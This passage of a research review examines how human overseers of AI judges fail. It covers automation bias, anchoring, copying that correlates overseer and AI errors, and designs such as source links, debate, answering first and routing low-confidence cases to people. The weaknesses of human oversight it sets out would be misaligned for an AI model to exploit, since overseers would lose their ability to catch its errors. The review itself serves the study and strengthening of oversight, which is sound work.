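The problem persists with a stronger model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial comparing 101 physicians working with and without GPT-5.4 on requests for specialist advice. Access to the model improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Many physicians left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Plans combining the physicians' own recommendations with all of the model's would have outscored both the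 physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

That calculation shows that the physicians and the model had different things to contribute, but it works only when their answers can be added together, like recommendations in a treatment plan, and not when the answer is a yes-or-no verdict.

There is at least one report of synergy. Intelligibberish's *Human-AI Teams Outperform Both Humans and AI Alone* (2026) describes a randomised study in which staff reviewed medical records to find patients for cancer trials. Staff with AI help were reportedly more accurate than either staff or AI alone, but not significantly faster. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the published trials.

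The most detailed picture of how a pair can fall short comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an answer and sources from a system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to work out how the AI did alone and what happened to each kind of case:

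| First answers | Cases | Physician right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only physician right (opportunity) | 48 | 31 |
| Only AI right (risk) | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The AI alone was right on 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). Choosing the correct answer whenever either the physician or the AI had it would have been right on 692 (94.0%). The assisted physicians got 36 fewer cases right than the AI. They kept their own correct answer in 31 cases that the AI got wrong. But they rejected the AI's correct answer in 61 cases they had first got wrong, and in 6 more they switched away from a correct answer that both they and the AI had given.

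To match the AI, with everything else unchanged, the physicians would have had to accept its correct answer in 146 (85%) of the 171 cases they first got wrong. They accepted it in 64%. Accepting more of the AI's answers would help only if they did not also accept more of its errors. They had already abandoned their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

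## How do deference and anchoring make a person repeat the AI's errors?

Some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. An overseer who does the same repeats the AI judge's error instead of correcting it.

An overseer can come to repeat the AI's errors in at least four ways. They may reasonably defer to an AI judge with a better record. They may start from the AI's answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. They may examine the case less carefully because the AI has already examined it. Or they may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation of a view that came partly from the AI.

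### What copying does to a second opinion

Suppose an AI judge is right on 85% of cases and an overseer on 75%, and their errors are independent. If the overseer then sees the AI's verdicts, copies them on a random 60% of cases, and judges the other 40% as before, the overseer's accuracy rises to 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 75% = 81%.

But the overseer can correct the AI only when they don't copy it. Their correction rate falls from 75% to 0.4 × 75% = 30%, so the share of all cases in which they can correct an AI error falls from 11.25% to 4.5%.

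| Cases copied | Overseer's accuracy | Correction rate | Opportunity | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 11.25% | 0 |
| 30% | 78% | 52.5% | 7.9% | 0.26 |
| 60% | 81% | 30% | 4.5% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 84% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 0.88 |

The error correlation rises because the two judges are now both wrong on 10.5% of cases. Independent judges with accuracies of 85% and 81% would both be wrong on only 2.85%. Dividing the difference, 0.0765, by √(0.85 × 0.15 × 0.81 × 0.19), which is about 0.14, gives a correlation of 0.55.

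A more accurate overseer can therefore be a less useful check. Someone who reaches 81% accuracy by their own skill, with errors still independent of the AI's, could correct the AI on 12.15% of cases, nearly three times as many as the copier. Both have the same accuracy score, so a developer who tested reviewers only with the AI's help could not tell them apart.

Copying also makes agreement between the overseer and the AI weaker evidence that they are right. Before the overseer saw the AI's verdicts, the two agreed on 67.5% of cases and were right on 94.4% of those. When the overseer copies the AI on 60% of cases, they agree on 87% of cases but are right on only 87.9% of those.

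### Deferring for good reasons

Following a better judge is often the most accurate thing an overseer can do. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a formula that separates sensible deference from excessive deference. For a choice between two answers, it multiplies three sets of odds:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's verdict)^β × (prior odds)^γ

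If all three exponents are 1, this is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, applied to two independent pieces of information. If β is above 1, the person gives the AI's verdict too much weight.

Suppose safe and unsafe plans are equally common, and an AI judge that is right 85% of the time on both kinds calls a plan unsafe. Its verdict gives odds of 5.7 to 1 for "unsafe". If the overseer's own reading favours "safe" by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 1.9 to 1 for "unsafe", and the overseer should defer to the AI. If the overseer has stronger evidence that favours "safe" by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 1.6 to 1 for "safe", and the overseer should overrule the AI. An overseer who defers in this way overrules the AI only when their own evidence is stronger than its verdict.

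With β at 2, the AI's verdict counts as odds of 32 to 1. The combined odds then favor "unsafe" by 3.6 to 1, even against the stronger evidence, so the overseer repeats the AI's error.

Reasoned deference has two weaknesses as a form of oversight. An overseer who can't tell strong objections from weak ones does best to follow the AI every time, and so corrects none of its errors. Deference also depends on an accurate estimate of the AI's reliability. If the AI judge were right only 58% of the time, its verdict would carry odds of 1.4 to 1, and the overseer should go with their own 3-to-1 hunch.

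### Adjusting too little

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. When people start from a given answer, they tend to adjust away from it only until they reach something plausible, which is often too soon. Later researchers explained this as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, which implies that people adjust further when they have more time.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who used ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass a class. The workers practised on 15 students, learning the right answer each time. They then judged 36 more while seeing a simple statistical model's prediction for each. For eight of these students, the model's prediction was correct but the researchers displayed the opposite. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student,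 depending on the block, and the blocks came in random order.

People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Reasoned deference can't easily explain the difference, because people had the same information about the model's reliability under both time limits. But extra time also lets people read more of the ten facts. Because everyone saw a prediction in the main test, the experiment can't show whether people working alone would have improved just as much.

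Some of the deference in the experiment was also based on a wrong number. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases, but only 58.3% of the predictions shown in the main test were right.

That figure implies that the model was also wrong on about 7 of the 28 students whose predictions the researchers had not reversed. People disagreed with only about 10% of those 28 predictions, so they challenged at most about 40% of the model's own errors. The reversed predictions were easier to catch, probably because they conflicted with the facts on the screen. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how many of an AI's natural errors people would notice.

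### Looking less carefully

Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking the evidence, began in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always accurate.

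Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students with it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The published averages imply that the group without the aid got about 11.8 of the 12 critical events right, and the group with it about 5.6. As in the copying model, accuracy rose while the ability to catch the aid's errors fell. (The scoring was lenient on unannounced events, where any response counted as noticing, but this applied to both groups.)

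Students estimated that the aid announced events correctly about 81% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, so they did not simply believe it was infallible. Those who saw it as taking over responsibility for the monitoring followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Students answered the questions afterwards, so this does not prove that handing over responsibility caused the errors.

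Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

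Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study from July 2026 in which ten specialists read mammograms (breast X-rays) alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, which appears to be a conference abstract of the same study.

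The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these when working alone but only 39% when using the AI. Readers also looked slightly less closely with the AI, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole 32-point drop. Readers may have looked at the cancers and then discounted what they saw because the AI had marked nothing there.

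The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool displayed a score with each mark, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did when the AI's marks carried scores of 10% and 35%.

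AI advice can also direct attention usefully. An earlier eye-tracking study, described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that an AI system helped radiologists detect cancer more accurately and spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. Focusing on what the AI has marked helps when the AI is right, but leaves less attention for what it has missed.

### Mistaking an echo for confirmation

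An overseer who has seen the AI's answer may form a similar view and then feel more confident because the AI agrees. If the overseer's view came partly from the AI, they are counting the same information twice. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants estimated an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent, imprecise estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. Anyone who noticed the overlap could work out the original four estimates and average them.

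Suppose the four estimates are 200, 100, 100 and 100, which average 125. The second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, which average 162.5 because the first estimate has influenced all four.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant's neglect from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. Among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages, the median was 0.68, which would produce an answer of about 150 in this example. Among the 47 who saw independent estimates, it was 0.05. Higher stakes barely lowered the median, to 0.65, but a simpler version of the task lowered it to 0.00, so people can evidently allow for overlap when it is easy to see.

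An overseer has a harder problem, because nobody tells them how much the AI's answer has influenced their own. In the copying model, 12.1% of the verdicts on which the two judges agree would be wrong, but someone who assumed the judges were independent would expect 5.6%.

Consulting more AI systems can strengthen the illusion if people don't allow for the systems' shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

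### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often people adopt an AI's errors by planting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

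| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to reach the correct grade, but they still got fewer than half of those cases right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily led towards a grade that was too high.

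These figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the study used no real AI system, so it measured reactions to advice that people believed came from one. Planted errors may also differ from the errors a real system would make.

A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of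 physicians in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

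Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 29 points to roughly 62%, so physicians would still have diagnosed most of them correctly. The trial measured the harm from bad advice relative to good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether using this AI was better than using none.

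In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients with correct decision-support alerts, incorrect alerts or no decision support. In the simplest scenarios, students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors with correct support than with no support, and 33.3% more with incorrect support. They also accepted 65.8% of false alerts.

If we count only missed errors, such a system would do more good than harm unless it was wrong more than about half the time. But its users would miss more of the errors it failed to flag than they would have missed without it. A hospital that wants fewer prescribing errors overall could accept this, but an overseer whose task is to catch the system's failures would catch fewer of them.

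### One AI advising many people

Copying does more damage when several overseers see the same AI verdict, because their errors then correlate. If nine overseers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 95.1% of the time. If each also sees the verdict of an AI judge that is 85% accurate, and independently copies it in 60% of cases, each overseer's accuracy rises to 81% but the majority's falls to 86.4%.

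Adding more overseers would not make up for the loss. With these numbers, if people copy the AI more than a third of the time, a very large panel would nearly always repeat the AI's verdict, right or wrong, and so be right 85% of the time. The same happens with judges who copy an opinion leader too often.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) reports the classic experiment on shared influence, which involved no AI. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw their group's average estimate, some saw every member's estimate, and some saw neither.

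After students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become much more accurate. The range of answers narrowed, so the correct answer more often lay near its edge or outside it. The students also grew more confident as their answers converged, even though their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

Adding a second person may not reduce errors. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone on the flight task with 48 pairs. The pairs did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events or follow significantly fewer wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors.

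### People also reject good advice

People follow AI advice selectively. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on choosing between two manoeuvres, participants followed an automated aid 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. They evidently noticed some of its errors, but also rejected about a quarter of its correct recommendations.

The same person can rely too much on an AI's wrong verdicts and too little on its right ones. An AI judge that is 85% accurate gives about 5.7 right verdicts for every wrong one, so to beat it on yes-or-no questions, an overseer must be more than 5.7 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. In the manoeuvre experiment, people were only about 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At that ratio, they could improve only on an aid that was right less than 64% of the time.

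In the copying model, the overseer copies at random and rejects 30% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones. A more selective overseer might copy 60% of the right verdicts but only 20% of the wrong ones, and so reject 60% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. That overseer would be right 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. Methods that delay or withhold the AI's verdict are meant to preserve this kind of independent judgment.

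In many experiments the main problem is too little reliance. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* suggests that people given an automated aid more accurate than they are still fall short of its accuracy, partly because some trust it too little. According to an essay in the medical journal JAMA, described by Medical Economics in August 2026, about 75% of relevant studies find *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The essay reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

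These findings are compatible with the planted-error experiments, since people can underuse advice on average and still often copy its mistakes. But they mean that telling overseers to trust the AI less may lose more correct answers than it gains. In the copying model, an overseer who stopped copying would correct the AI more often, but their accuracy would fall from 81% to 75%.

### Have models' errors spread to human forecasters?

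If many people consult similar models, their errors could become correlated even if they never communicate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probabilities of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed, gave probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

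Some of that overlap is unavoidable. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Two forecasters who both say "about 50%" for each of a series of coin tosses will have almost perfectly correlated errors, because each toss makes both forecasts too high or both too low. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but a fairer comparison would use people's errors on the same questions.

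Spiro tested whether the models had influenced people by examining 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for this, the models' estimated influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence that people resisted the models' errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The second forecast for each question came from early 2023, when probably few people had much practice with ChatGPT. Spiro also measured the pull using later models, which those forecasters could not have consulted. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason not to defer. The site reports a median, which would barely move if a minority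 of users copied the models.

Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models tended to overestimate the chance of an event. Across five topics, the two patterns correlated at 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 afterwards, though with so few topics the change could easily be due to chance. The early resemblance cannot have come from people copying ChatGPT. Models may have learned human biases from their training data, or both may have misjudged the same surprising events. Shared errors therefore do not by themselves show that a person or an AI copied the other. A stronger test is to change the AI's answer at random and see whether the person's answer changes with it.

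## Can a reviewer be helped without being led to the AI's answer?

An overseer who distrusts every AI verdict equally rejects correct ones along with wrong ones. A better way of showing AI advice has to change which verdicts the overseer rejects. Researchers can check whether it does by measuring both the assisted overseer's accuracy when the AI judge is right and their correction rate when it is wrong.

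When the AI judge is accurate, the overseer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right affects overall accuracy much more than their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. The assisted overseer in the earlier example was right on 770 of the 850 sentences the AI judge got right (90.6%) and on 30 of the 150 it got wrong (20%). A new design that doubled the correction rate to 40% would add 30 correct verdicts, but the overseer would lose as many if their accuracy on the other 850 sentences fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. A design can therefore make the overseer a much better check on the AI without raising their overall accuracy.

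### Explanations

In principle, an overseer who sees the AI's reasons can notice when they are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 online workers, about 100 for each version of each task. The workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, an early language model. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which RoBERTa's accuracy, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions, was close to people's.

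Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase that gain on any task.

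The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest most people found the AI's mistakes on books obvious and learned to rely on it less. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set, so a few unusual reviews could account for the difference.

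The team also tried arguing against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was least confident, so doubting all of those answers would cause more errors than it prevented.

Experiments with newer systems have mostly confirmed this result. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice based on both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed. People followed its advice more often when they saw the conclusions agree, but seeing them conflict made no difference. Written explanations also made people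 follow the advice more, without helping them tell good advice from bad. (The researchers made agreement uninformative on purpose. In a real system it may be a sign of reliability, and following it could be sensible.)

In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model's predictions. Analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, or how often they followed wrong predictions or rejected right ones.

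### Sources

An overseer could instead see the evidence and reach their own conclusion. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers check claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. The AI was GPT-3.5, which read ten Wikipedia passages before answering and was right on 78% of the claims.

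| Shown with the claim | Human accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages only | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and both were lower than GPT-3.5's accuracy alone. But people were much better at disagreeing with a wrong verdict when they had the passages. If the rates in the table held for other AI systems, passages would beat explanations on overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 70% of the time.

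A correction rate of 54% is also close to what people would get by guessing on true-or-false claims, and only slightly above the 49% for people with no help. With 16 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is little sign that the passages helped people answer correctly, although they didn't lead people to the wrong answer.

One reason may be that people and the AI relied on the same search. GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of claims when the passages contained all the evidence needed, and on 67.6% when some was missing. People who read the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. An overseer who sees only what the AI found can therefore make the same errors without seeing the AI's answer.

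A later experiment with a stronger model produced a more hopeful result for sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people obscure factual questions with two possible answers. They used GPT-4o to write explanations for both right and wrong answers, and took links to relevant web pages from the search engine Perplexity.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Human accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
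|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations again made people follow right and wrong answers alike. Links improved both numbers, so they helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement in the correction rate.

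Even with links alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong without help. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which an overseer can't take for granted.

Both experiments suggest that an explanation does help reviewers when it contradicts itself. One wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' study stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this. In Si and colleagues' study, self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting an explanation. Reviewers don't get this help when the AI's explanation for a wrong answer is consistent.

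### Arguments for both sides

An AI can also argue for each answer and leave the choice to the overseer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, overseers shown arguments for both sides corrected 56% of the AI's errors, compared with 35% when shown a single explanation. But when the AI was right, their accuracy was 73% instead of 87%. At those rates, showing both sides gives higher overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

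People most often chose the side with the stronger argument, and GPT-3.5 could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument in favour repeated this ranking as a fact from Wikipedia, and the argument against gave the correct ranking, fifth. Without the source, a reader could not tell which ranking was invented.

Stronger models can answer each other's points. *Debate* is a proposed method for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Judges chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar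 to most people, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI consultant arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after talking to a consultant.

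This result is more favourable than the one with GPT-3.5, but the two experiments compared two-sided arguments with different kinds of advice. Carro and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time, whereas GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time. Two-sided arguments should look better against an adviser that is right only half the time, even if the debaters are no more skilful. Carro and colleagues' experiment is a good test of what happens when an AI may be arguing for a falsehood, but it doesn't show that debate beats ordinary advice from an accurate AI.

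Even with debate, people were also far less accurate than the best AI judges. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8% of the time before reading any debate and 90.4% afterwards. People's best result was 65.3%, from a weighted vote of several judges. Debate therefore produced augmentation but fell far short of synergy.

### Answering first

Another remedy for anchoring is to have the overseer answer before seeing the AI's verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which interrupt quick judgments to make people think. One group answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request.

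The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The figures for cases the AI got right follow from the published averages:

| Design | Right ingredient when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% |
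| AI's suggestion and explanation at once | 72% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the correction rate. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so luck cannot explain most of this gain. But people with no AI still got far more of these cases right. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with cognitive forcing and 56% without it, because people also accepted fewer correct suggestions. The results combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they don't show how much it helped to answer first.

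*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of having professionals answer before seeing the AI's assessment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

The AI displayed a red triangle beside any finding it marked with at least 60% confidence. Findings just above and just below that cutoff should be about equally visible in the X-ray, so a jump in how often radiologists reported them measures the triangle's effect. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output reported 25% and 40%.

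Answering first therefore reduced anchoring, but its effects on accuracy were mixed. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answer immediately. When the AI was right, they scored 94% instead of 96%. With so few radiologists, the 4-point gain could be due to chance. Even if it was real, it could not make up for the 2-point loss, because the AI was right on 94% of all findings.

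The trial of GPT-4 by Everett and colleagues also offers little evidence that clinicians are more accurate when they answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, which could be chance, but 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. Staying closer to GPT-4's answer would be expected to help, since GPT-4 outscored unassisted clinicians. The scores do not separate good advice from bad, so answering first may still have helped clinicians resist GPT-4's errors.

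### Time, dislike and loyalty to a first answer

Answering first need not take much longer. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. In the GPT-4 trial, clinicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. Reading sources takes more time. Si and colleagues' participants took 2.5 minutes per claim when given passages and 1 minute when given an explanation.

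Reviewers may dislike the extra step. Radiologists who answered first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. They also rated it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex, but not significantly less trustworthy or appealing. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction surveys could lead a developer to choose the weaker safeguard. But more than 95% of clinicians in both groups of the GPT-4 trial enjoyed using the system.

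The most serious drawback of answering before seeing the AI's answer may be that people stick to their first answer. Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's. That was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, although the AI was more accurate overall. The physicians who judged skin conditions with Llama-4 Scout also answered first but revised more readily, adopting the AI's correct answer in 64% of the cases they had got wrong.

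### What a recorded first answer preserves

An overseer's first answer is useful even if they later abandon it, because the AI's verdict on that case cannot have influenced it. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the overseer and the AI judge first disagreed on 220. If the overseer then sees the AI's verdicts and adopts every one, the final answers contain no disagreements and all 150 of the AI's errors. But the recorded first answers still identify the 220 disputed sentences, and the AI is wrong on 60 of those (27%), compared with 90 of the other 780 (12%). A developer could send the disputed sentences to another reviewer, who would see 40% of the AI's errors while rechecking 22% of the sentences.

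If the overseer had seen the AI's verdicts from the start and copied a random 60% of them, only 88 disagreements would remain, and 24 of the AI's errors would be among them. Nobody could identify the other 36 errors from the record.

Recording overseers' first answers also makes it possible to measure deference. If an overseer's only answer matches the AI's, they may have copied it or reached it independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their initial answer to the AI's. Calculating it separately for right and wrong advice shows whether people switch when they should.

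Even when overseers answer before seeing the AI's answer, their judgment may not be fully independent. They may have picked up the AI's habits on earlier cases, or may answer carelessly because help is coming. The AI can also copy the overseer's answer. In the GPT-4 trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told GPT-4 to ignore those answers when making its own diagnoses, but in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. To keep both opinions independent, a developer would need to record the AI's answer before giving it the overseer's.

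## Has pairing beaten the better judge on tasks of checking AI output?

Three linked studies test pairing on tasks similar to AI oversight, such as fact-checking a chatbot's sentences, spotting deceptive assistants and deciding whether a robot should refuse a task. In the earliest study, sending some cases to people clearly beat the better single judge. In the later two, which cover many more kinds of task, sending some cases to unassisted people gained less than one percentage point overall.

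All three teams recruited non-specialist online workers through Prolific. Their AI judges were a specially trained Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first study, GPT-5-mini in the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in the third. Models stronger than all of these have since been released.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues built an AI judge that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for each one, selects quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict of the rest (about 33 on average). They used the share of those runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence, which could therefore range from 50% to 100%.

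Separately, 475 people judged the same 1,918 sentences without AI help, though they could research them online. The team then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise used a majority vote of the people. At a threshold of 62%, people decided 280 sentences. The figures for the other 1,638 follow from the published totals:

| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
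|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 60.5% | 92.3% | 87.7% |
| Majority vote of people | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Routing | 71.3% | 92.3% | 89.3% |

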